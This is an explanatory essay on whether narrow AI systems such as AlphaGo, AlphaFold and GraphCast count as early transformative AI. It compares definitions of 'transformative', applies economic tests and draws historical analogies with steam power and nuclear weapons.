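# Whether narrow specialist AI systems count as early transformative AI

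## What are these systems, and what are the two ways of reading them?

A specialist AI system, also called narrow AI, is built and trained for one kind of task. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast forecasts the weather. All three came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google and now called Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model performs a wide range of distinct tasks, as the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, uses the term in a similar way.

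Transformative AI is most commonly defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most current expectations of such a transition rest on language models, but the specialist systems AlphaGo and AlphaFold outperformed everything else in their fields years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some writers treat specialist systems as the first stage of the transformation, while others consider them a separate line of work that happens to share the name "AI".

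### How the systems learn

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A network takes its input, such as a board position or a sentence, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output.

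A network's parameters start out random, and its output is worthless until training corrects them. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast on 39 years of weather records. Their training program compared the network's forecast with the weather that had followed, measured the error, and shifted each of the network's 36.7 million parameters slightly in the direction that reduced the error. It repeated this for about four weeks.

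That procedure needs a right answer to compare with, but reinforcement learning needs only a score. The system acts, the training program scores the outcome, and the choices that led to good scores become more likely. For a game-playing system, the score can be as simple as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In self-play, the system plays against a copy of itself, so only computing power limits the number of practice games.

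A language model is a neural network that learns to predict which words come next in a text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Models trained this way transfer unusually well to new tasks. AI100, a Stanford University study of the field, reported in 2021 that transformers, the network design behind language models, can take on difficult new tasks with little or no retraining and can also take images and protein structures as input.

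### Three families of specialist systems

A Go program takes in the position of the stones and puts out a move. AlphaGo used one kind of network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that in 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost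 no games to the chess program Stockfish, lost eight to the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind Go program 60–40.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely explains what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 uses a protein's amino acid sequence, together with the sequences of related proteins, to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It was tested in a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error there of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold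 2's typical error was less than the width of one atom, compared with two for the next best method.

Weather forecasting already had a strong method before machine learning. Physics-based models compute the future state of the atmosphere from the equations of motion and heat. GraphCast, a machine-learned model, contains no such equations. It predicts the world's weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago, then feeds its predictions back in as input until it reaches ten days. A ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the best single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. ECMWF now runs a machine-learned model, AIFS, beside its physics-based one. ECMWF's *2025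 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables, though AIFS tends to under-predict the intensity of tropical cyclones and the physics-based model is still indispensable for fine detail.

The main dates are these:

- 1997: Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that relied on search and hand-written rules, defeats the world chess champion.
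- March 2016: AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol.
- December 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaZero.
- 2020: AlphaFold 2 wins the protein-structure contest. A public database of its predictions opens in July 2021, and by version 6 it holds more than 241 million structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.
- December 2022: the GraphCast paper appears.
- October 2024: computational protein design and protein-structure prediction share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
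- February 2025: AIFS goes into daily operation, as ECMWF (2025) announced. A second version, which ECMWF (2026) brought in on 12 May 2026, adds forecasts of waves and snow cover.

### Narrow and general as a matter of degree

Some AI systems described as narrow are much broader than others. A self-driving car has to recognise a cyclist, predict what the cyclist will do and plan a path around them, which is a good deal broader than playing Go. Sorting systems into narrow and general still works for many purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts them this way, covering only general-purpose AI and leaving out "narrow systems such as self-driving cars".

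AlphaZero is harder to classify. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong, because one design mastered three games. But Silver and colleagues used this fairly general learning method to train a separate, narrow player for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish at chess cannot play Go. GraphCast is a single network, but it predicts 227 quantities at every point on its global grid, and its forecasts also proved useful for tracking cyclones, though it wasn't trained specifically for that. Whether this counts as one task or many depends on how narrowly a task is defined.

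A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to keep breadth apart from skill. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate each system twice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard. The result is a grid, which they describe as approximate:

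| Performance | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (as of 2023) |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
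| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold and AlphaZero at the highest performance level, in the narrow column of their grid. They rate the language models of the time as broad but mediocre. That rating is now badly out of date. They gave mathematics as an example of a task on which language models were still at the lowest level, but by 2025 a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grid doesn't include a weather model, and one would be hard to place because the thresholds compare a system with skilled people, whereas GraphCast was competing with a simulation run on a supercomputer.

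In their grid, Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, whatever its internal mechanism, and they rate its potential, whether or not anyone has used it. So a "superhuman" rating doesn't measure how much a system has changed the world or show which later systems borrowed from it. They discuss consequences separately, and expect some from both narrow and general systems. They think competent narrow AI, used as a tool, could disrupt established industries. They see rapid societal change as a risk of AI that works as a collaborator, a role they think will likely become possible with either a narrow system at level 3 or a general one at level 2. They link wider economic disruption and job displacement to general systems at level 3. Narrow systems can therefore be disruptive in their scheme, but they tend to need higher performance than general systems to take on the same role.

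*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, proposes a more detailed measure of breadth. It would test each system on ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plot its rank against a sample of human adults on each. A Go program would presumably score near the bottom on most of them.

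### The early-phase reading

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, set out the early-phase reading in full in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He argues that AlphaGo's victory began the modern era of AI. Go has far too many possible positions for any computer to go through, but AlphaGo showed that neural networks, search and reinforcement learning could together find good moves. Many scientific problems also require finding a few good candidates among an enormous number. This led to AlphaFold and later to AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search methods to prove mathematical statements. Hassabis adds that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

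Hassabis is describing his own laboratory's work, so it is no surprise that he presents its progress as straightforward. But the essay calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says the deepest breakthroughs will need general systems, which could use AlphaFold as a tool.

Others emphasise what the systems have already done for science. *Introductory Notes* (2026), which opens an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, presents AlphaFold as proof that AI can learn the regularities of biology from data, and reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used its predictions. There is also a conceptual argument for this reading. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), writing about AI policy, held that advanced AI could have "truly transformative effects on society" without having all human abilities. If so, narrowness alone does not stop a system from counting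 as transformative.

### The separate-lineage reading

For *The myth of the monolith* (2025), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Cameron Kerry and Saurabh Mishra gathered data on more than 20,000 tasks on which researchers measure AI systems, and found that language is one area among many. They grant that the same basic methods, such as the error-correcting training described above, are used throughout the field, but deny that this makes AI one technology. They point out that most systems for autonomous driving or medical imaging are specialised models, and that language models do not drive progress there. They cite AlphaFold and GraphCast as examples of a branch of AI that is growing alongside chatbots.

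A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) makes a similar distinction. According to the commentary, the best AI anyone could build for decades was narrow, such as Deep Blue or AlphaFold, which far exceeded human level but only at one highly specific task. It credits language models with making general AI seem closer now.

Both texts take the specialist systems seriously. Kerry and Mishra worry that enthusiasm for language models will crowd out investment in scientific machine learning and robotics, which suggests they consider those fields important. They deny that language models drive progress in the specialist fields, while Hassabis says that methods from a specialist field went into language models. Both could be true, because the claims concern influence in opposite directions.

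### Two questions, four combinations

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The question about effects is whether specialist systems have changed society, or some large part of it, enough to be called "transformative". The question about descent is whether today's general-purpose models got their methods from specialist systems. An answer to one does not settle the other, so there are four possible positions.

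| | General-purpose models descend from specialist systems | General-purpose models do not descend from them |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist systems have had transformative effects | They began the transformation and also supplied methods for its next stage. | They brought about a transformation of their own, alongside language models. |
| Specialist systems have not had transformative effects | They are ancestors: important to the history of the technology, with modest effects of their own. | They are impressive tools on a separate branch. |

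If Go programs changed nothing outside Go, but the engineers who built today's general models adopted self-play and search from them, AlphaGo would be an ancestor of those models without being transformative. Machine-learned weather models would be transformative but not ancestors if their forecasts reshaped farming, shipping and insurance while the weather models contributed nothing to language models.

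The evidence divides in the same way. The use of AlphaFold's predictions by 3.3 million scientists is evidence about effects, and would be even if chatbots had never existed. Gemini's use of AlphaGo's techniques is evidence about descent, whether or not AlphaGo itself was ever useful to anyone. Hassabis's essay contains both kinds of evidence, which is part of its appeal, but accepting one kind is not a reason to accept the other.

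The answers may also differ between families of systems, with game-players in one cell of the table and weather models in another. The lower-left cell also involves a dispute about wording. If general-purpose models do transform society, some people will call the earlier systems that led to them the early phase of that transformation, even if those systems changed little by themselves. Others will reserve the phrase for systems that helped transform society directly.

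## What must an AI system do to count as transformative?

Writers on AI use "transformative" to mean very different things. Some mean a change in society as large as the industrial revolution. Others would accept a permanent change in one field, and at least one definition concerns the breadth of a system's abilities rather than its effects. A specialist system such as AlphaFold can therefore count as transformative under one definition and not another, even when everyone agrees on what it has done.

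### A revolution, or one of three conditions

The usual definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he considered the most significant developments in history. The definition sets no conditions on how the AI works or how many tasks it can do.

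"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- The research condition: AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- The jobs condition: AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
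- The direct condition: a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

AlphaFold is probably the best candidate among the specialist systems, but it does not meet the research condition. A biologist still has to choose the protein, decide why its shape matters, check the prediction and work out what to make with it. Go programs and weather models are even further from meeting the condition. None of these systems could do most of the world's jobs either.

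The direct condition is different, because a system could meet it while remaining entirely specialised. Software that could only recognise faces would qualify if the surveillance built on it changed civilisation enough. But this condition doesn't fit AlphaFold very well. If AlphaFold ever leads to a transformation, it will presumably be through drugs or enzymes that people design with its help. That makes it a research tool, and the research condition requires AI that can do the research without people.

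In a piece published on 6 May 2016, Karnofsky seems to give reasons both for and against counting narrow systems as transformative. He allows for AI whose impact comes from "a relatively small number of domains", and one of his examples is AI that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science while being limited in others. AlphaFold 2, which appeared four years later, comes close to fitting that description. Yet he stresses unaided research to draw "a clear distinction from the types of AI systems that ...", and those systems included AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol two months earlier.

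The conflict is smaller than it looks. The requirement that the AI work unaided concerns what it could do, and Karnofsky thinks people and such systems might make faster progress together. He also says neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that meets the detailed one quite likely meets the rough one, but a system that fails all three conditions could still meet the rough one. A protein predictor that never designed an experiment wouldn't qualify on its abilities alone, but it would still be transformative in the rough sense if the biology it made possible changed the world as much as steam power did.

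### How large a change?

By 2019 the foundation had found that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale of change he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

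This is a very high bar. The second industrial revolution brought electric light, telephones and the internal combustion engine. If that falls short, a specialist AI system would have to do more for human life than electrification did. None has done so, which is clear without a detailed study of proteins or weather, because a change of that size would be visible in worldwide figures for health and income.

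However, one of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI is a speedup of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution, which Muehlhauser lists among the events that are much too small to qualify. Timing may reconcile the two views. The Scientific Revolution did little for the average person's health or income in the 17th century, but it may have helped bring about the industrial revolution, which improved both. If so, a scientific tool could be transformative long before health or income changed. Muehlhauser allows for such delays in a footnote, which bears on what "early" means. Allowing for them makes the definition much harder to apply to AlphaFold, because a transition may have started even if none is visible today.

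### Smaller transformations

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, set a lower bar in 2018, defining transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, surveys the competing definitions and adopts Dafoe's as a middle ground. The report also gives a reason to take specialist systems seriously, which is that people can choose to use AI only where it is strongest, so its potential depends more on its strengths than on its weaknesses. One of the report's examples of a strength is protein-structure prediction.

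The trouble with Dafoe's wording, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, is that it explains "transformative" by means of "radical", and "radical" is no clearer. Their own proposal starts from irreversibility. A transformative technology changes the course of some part of human life in a way that people cannot, in practice, undo. They then ask two further questions about the change: how broad it is, meaning how many important aspects of life it affects, and how extreme it is, meaning how large it is for the time it takes. This gives them three levels:

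- Narrowly transformative AI has the potential for practically irreversible change mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education.
- Transformative AI has the potential for practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life. One sign of it would be a general rise in economic productivity.
- Radically transformative AI meets the same standard, and its effects are extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

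Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as their model for the narrow level. After 1945 no great power could plan a war as it had before, and the knowledge of how to build the bomb was permanent, but the change stayed mostly within warfare and diplomacy. Electricity, their model for the middle level, changed almost everything people do at home and at work. They had not yet made this distinction in the 2019 version of their paper, which had only two levels and listed nuclear power next to electricity in the lower one.

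In this scheme, breadth describes the change a technology causes, regardless of how many things the technology can do. A steam engine only turns heat into motion, yet steam power changed textiles, mining and transport. So a system that does one thing could in principle reach any of the three levels.

The narrow level still seems to fit specialist systems best, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think existing AI could reach it without further technical advances. Their examples are surveillance and swarms of armed drones. Permanence alone is not enough to place AlphaFold at this level. Biologists cannot unlearn its 241 million predicted structures, but the same is true of any published result, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is still in use because switching is too much trouble. A better test is whether biologists have reorganised their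 work around the predictions so thoroughly that going back would be very hard. Weather forecasting so far seems not to meet this test, at least at ECMWF, which could fall back on its physics-based model. AI may well have changed Go permanently, but a board game hardly belongs in the same category as warfare or education.

The word "potential" also makes these definitions much easier to meet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include it because nobody can be certain in advance what a new kind of AI will do to society. That is reasonable for a system that has just appeared, but almost any powerful tool has the potential to change its field permanently, so AlphaFold easily qualifies on potential alone. Its database has now been public for more than five years, so it makes more sense to judge AlphaFold by its actual effects.

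### A definition that excludes specialists

Unlike the definitions so far, the one Horowitz (2018) gives in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* excludes systems with only one ability. He places AI systems on a line from narrow AI to a superintelligent general AI that could think for itself. His example of narrow AI is AlphaGo, which does one specific task and has "no prospect of doing anything beyond that task". Transformative AI lies between the two ends and "can go beyond a narrow task" without being superintelligent.

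This definition excludes specialist systems whatever their effects. Even if AlphaFold led to a cure for every known disease, it would not be transformative AI, because it would still only predict the structures of molecules.

Horowitz uses "transformative" to describe how much an AI system can do, even though he credits the term to a talk by Dafoe, whose definition from the same year is entirely about AI's effects on the world. Horowitz still treats narrow AI as important, and most of his article is about how narrow systems could shift the balance of military power over the following two decades. He expects image recognition, for instance, to help militaries that are already rich, and he compares AI as a whole to electricity and the combustion engine.

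Horowitz's own account of military history also suggests that what a technology can do is a poor guide to its effects. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used much the same ships as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. If Horowitz is right that adoption matters at least as much as the technology, then knowing that a system is narrow is little help in predicting how much change it will cause. His definition is useful for sorting systems by type, but not for finding out whether AlphaFold has mattered.

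### The economists' tests

Economists distinguish general-purpose technologies, which reshape whole economies, from technologies that are merely successful. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives three criteria for a general-purpose technology: many sectors use it, it prompts further invention in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor is a standard example, with effects in manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building. The criteria reinforce each other, because a better motor makes it worthwhile to design new machines around it, and demand for those machines makes it worthwhile to improve the motor again.

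That loop is why such technologies matter for growth. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, and that the effect fades once everyone who wants the innovation has it. Suppose a new machine makes every bakery 10% more productive. Output per baker grows faster for the few years when bakeries are buying the machine, then returns to its old growth rate at a higher level. A general-purpose technology keeps restarting this process, because each improvement in it sets off another round of inventions and purchases.

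Specialist systems can meet the improvement criterion, since AlphaGo and ECMWF's machine-learned model both had successors within two years, but wide use is harder for them to meet. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) distinguishes between a technology that has many uses and one that is widely used. A general-purpose technology needs both. A single-purpose technology can be essential to one or a few industries and still not qualify.

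A Go program clearly fails. AlphaFold is useful in medicine, farming and industrial chemistry, but only for work involving proteins. Machine-learned weather models come closest, since farms, airlines and power companies all depend on forecasts. However, Vannuccini and Prytkova include another criterion from the literature, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Those industries already had forecasts from physics-based models, which are a very close substitute for the machine-learned ones.

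The result changes if the test is applied to the method the systems share. Cockburn and colleagues contrast robots built for narrow tasks with deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which they think may well be general-purpose. AlphaFold and GraphCast were both built with deep learning, but it would be a mistake to credit AlphaFold with the breadth of deep learning, just as it would be to credit the vacuum cleaner with everything electricity has done.

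Even for AI as a whole, whether it counts as a general-purpose technology has depended on the date. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova concluded that the label was premature, citing a US survey in which only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning in 2017. By March 2026, about 17% of US firms used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Baily and colleagues. They think the timing fits a rise driven by generative AI, which produces text, images and code. The newer figures therefore strengthen the case for general-purpose models but add very little to the case for Go programs or protein predictors.

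The other idea from economics, the invention of a method of inventing, suits AlphaFold much better. The economist Zvi Griliches used this phrase in the 1950s to describe hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing separate inbred lines. The discovery of a reliable way to do this let them create many varieties, each suited to a different place. Cockburn and colleagues add the example of lenses, which were useful in spectacles but also, in microscopes and telescopes, let people study subjects that nobody could have studied before.

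An invention of this kind need not be useful in many fields. Cockburn and colleagues say that the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, had a profound effect on how biomedical research works, but it has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace. They also warn that many research tools do not qualify, because they make an existing procedure cheaper or better without changing the general approach.

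It is unclear from the wording whether AlphaFold belongs with the OncoMouse or with these ordinary tools. If biologists ask the same questions as before and just get each structure sooner, it is an ordinary tool, though a very good one, but if they now take on projects that nobody would have attempted when a single structure could take months, it is a new method of inventing. Vannuccini and Prytkova lean towards the second view for AI in general, and protein folding is one of their examples. They also cite work from 2020 on the health sciences, which found that deep learning was still only an aid to existing research practices. That work predates the public release of AlphaFold 2's predictions, so it can't settle the question.

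People use weather forecasts directly, so a better forecasting model is not normally a method of invention. Neither is a Go program, unless its training methods turn out to be useful elsewhere, which is a question about what later systems derive from it.

The breeders who used hybridisation did all the thinking themselves, with a better method, and the effect on farm productivity was huge. An AI that provided a similar method would not meet the research condition, or qualify under any other part of Karnofsky's detailed definition, unless it could also do the breeders' thinking. It would fit the economists' idea of a method of inventing, but that idea sets no minimum effect, so a method can fit it and still have far too small an effect to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

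### Half of all wages

The jobs condition is the only one that includes a number, so we can work out how far specialist systems are from meeting it. A very generous estimate would assume that AlphaFold and related systems could do everything biochemists and microbiologists do, and that weather models could do everything atmospheric scientists do. It would then measure the share of wages that goes to those occupations.

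The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of jobs and the average wage in each US occupation for May 2025. The figures for atmospheric scientists come from Wagedex's *Atmospheric and Space Scientists Salary*, which republishes the Bureau's data. An occupation's total pay is its number of jobs multiplied by its average wage, and its share of all US pay is that amount divided by the total for all occupations.

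| Occupation | Jobs | Average annual wage | Total wages | Share of all US wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric and space scientists | 10,000 | $106,110 | $1.06 billion | 0.010% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 33,830 | $129,840 | $4.39 billion | 0.040% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.85 billion | 0.017% |
| These three groups together | 62,770 | $116,330 | $7.30 billion | 0.067% |
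| All life, physical and social science occupations | 1,473,260 | $94,600 | $139 billion | 1.3% |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10.85 trillion | 100% |

The three groups earn about 0.07% of US wages and hold about 0.04% of US jobs. Their share of wages would have to be more than 700 times larger to reach 50%.

These figures are rough because Karnofsky's condition concerns the whole world and the jobs of 2016, while the survey covers only the United States and leaves out the armed forces, the self-employed and most of farming. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics page on atmospheric scientists also gives slightly different numbers (9,310 jobs at an average of $101,530). But correcting for such differences would not close a 700-fold gap. The assumption behind the calculation also favours the specialist systems, because predicting a structure or computing a forecast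 is only part of anyone's job.

However, the table also shows a reason to distrust wages as a measure of importance. All the life, physical and social sciences together make up 1.3% of US wages. AI that could replace all of these scientists might well meet the research condition, yet their work accounts for nowhere near half of all wages. Pay measures what science costs, which can be very different from what its results are worth to everyone else. Soil and plant scientists, the occupation that includes crop breeders, earn about 0.013% of US wages, yet hybrid corn transformed farm productivity. Similarly, a forecaster's salary is almost no guide to the value of a storm warning to a shipping company.

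The jobs condition tests for AI that replaces labour across the economy, which specialist systems don't do. Any large effects they have will come through what other people do with a protein structure or a forecast. A tiny wage share isn't evidence that such effects exist, but it does mean that anyone looking for them has to look at drugs, harvests and lives saved instead.

For AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the machine-learned weather models, as of December 2026, the definitions give the following verdicts:

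| Definition | Do the specialist systems count? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough: a transition like the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not so far | Evidence; the wording leaves room for specialists |
| Karnofsky, research condition: could do all the necessary work of scientists, unaided | No | Wording |
| Karnofsky, jobs condition: most jobs or over half of wages | No | Wording, with simple arithmetic |
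| Karnofsky, direct condition: technology with AI at its centre is the main driver of a transition | Not so far | Evidence |
| Dafoe: could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power | Unclear | Evidence, once someone says what "radical" means |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level: potential for irreversible change in one domain | AlphaFold plausibly; weather models perhaps; Go programs doubtful | Evidence |
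| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level: irreversible change across most of life | No sign of it from any single system | Evidence |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level: a shift in measures of human progress | Not so far | Evidence |
| Horowitz: abilities that go beyond a narrow task | No | Wording |
| General-purpose technology, as Cockburn and colleagues describe it | Go programs no; AlphaFold probably not; weather models arguable | Mostly wording; evidence for weather models |
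| Invention of a method of inventing, as Cockburn and colleagues describe it | AlphaFold possibly; the others no in their ordinary use | Evidence for AlphaFold; wording for the others |

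## When does a single-purpose machine count as the start of a larger change?

The early-phase reading does not need specialist systems to have transformed anything yet. A machine can fall short of every definition of "transformative" and still be where a transformation began, as long as something larger followed from it. So a lot depends on the word "early", which can mean at least three things:

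- A small instance: the machine already has the same kind of effect as the later technology, only less of it.
- A cause: the later technology exists partly because of the machine, even if their effects are quite different.
- A point of no return: once the machine existed, the later change was bound to come.

A single-purpose machine can be an early instance of a larger change without being a cause of it, or a cause without being an instance. Suppose AlphaFold speeds up drug research a little, and a general-purpose model later speeds it up enormously. AlphaFold would then be a small instance of the later change, even if the developers of the general model had learned nothing from it. A Go program, by contrast, might be a cause of later AI but have no comparable effects of its own.

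Older machines are better than AlphaFold for testing the three meanings, because historians already know what followed from those machines.

### A pump for mines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The falling piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. Nuvolari (2004) explains in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* that the piston moved too unevenly to drive machinery directly. Some factory owners used the engine to pump water onto a waterwheel instead, but for most of the century it was used almost only to pump water out of mines.

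James Watt came to design his own engine by repairing a small model of Newcomen's. The cylinder had to be cool to condense the steam properly, but cooling and reheating it at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel. Watt found that no adjustment to the existing design would solve both problems, and in 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He kept the cylinder, piston and rocking beam, so Newcomen's engine gave him most of a design as well as the problem to work on.

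Early steam engines left a lot of room for improvement in coal consumption. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the 19th century and 2 by the early 20th. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives these figures and estimates what the improvements were worth to the British economy.

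### How little steam added at first

Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides a country's productivity growth among its sources. Economists calculate the contribution of one kind of equipment by multiplying the growth in that equipment per worker by its share of national income. Steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, but income from steam engines was only about 0.1% of national income, so the contribution was 4.3% × 0.001, or roughly 0.004% a year. Crafts then added a similar amount for the falling cost of steam power, for a total of about 0.01% a year.

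Repeating this for later periods gives the following contributions to the yearly growth of output per worker:

| Period | Stationary steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% | none | 0.01% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% | none | 0.02% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12% | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.21% |

The first two rows add up to about 1% over 70 years. The next two add up to about 12% over 40 years, mostly from railways. In the published version of the study, Crafts (2004) put steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

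The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as factories reorganising around a better source of power. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and that counting them would make steam's effects look even more concentrated in the later period. The method also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without steam, since people would have put their money into something else.

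New technologies can take decades to affect productivity. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's major effect on productivity at about 80 years, and cites about 40 for electricity in the United States, counting from the first commercial power stations. AlphaFold 2 is six years old. If it has had no visible effect on national productivity, we can infer very little from that about whether it is the start of a larger change. However, the same argument could be made for a technology that never has a large effect.

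The answer also depends on which change is meant. The Newcomen engine was clearly an early stage of steam power, but its place in the industrial revolution is much less certain. Nuvolari argues that Britain industrialised in two overlapping phases. In the first, which lasted until about 1820, manufacturers mechanised production using mostly water, wind, animals and human muscle. Steam came into general use only from the 1840s. He warns against assuming that steam already had its later effects in the earlier period. Similarly, AlphaGo could have started a line of game-playing and mathematical systems without starting a transformation of society.

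### Nuclear weapons and the tests of succession

Nuclear weapons changed warfare immediately and enormously, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that they don't seem to have led to more broadly transformative technologies, "at least not directly". By contrast, they think steam power, and before it the domestication of plants, drove much wider changes, at least initially.

The size of a machine's early effects is a poor guide to whether it is the start of a larger change. Steam had added almost nothing to Britain's national income by 1760, while the atomic bomb had clearly changed relations between the great powers by 1950. Three other tests seem to work better.

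One test is whether the later technology used the earlier one's design. Watt's engine passes easily. Nuclear power stations partly pass too, since they use the same basic reaction as the bomb, but they didn't lead to a wider transformation. Shared technology is therefore good evidence that one machine helped to cause another, but not that the second machine will change the world.

Another test is whether the later technology would have come without the earlier machine, which is harder to judge for steam. Denis Papin had described a piston driven by condensing steam in 1690, and Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. Since several people were working on the idea, somebody would probably have built a practical engine even if Newcomen had not. But it might have taken decades longer, and Watt would have had no model Newcomen engine to repair. A machine that only makes a later technology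 arrive sooner is still a cause of it, but a less important one than a machine the later technology required.

The remaining test is whether effects grew continuously from the single-purpose machine to the larger change. Britain's steam power grew without a break, from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and more than 2 million in 1870. Nuclear power didn't keep growing like this. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) notes that nuclear power's share of the world's primary energy has stagnated since the 1990s, although in 1954 people dreamed of electricity "too cheap to meter".

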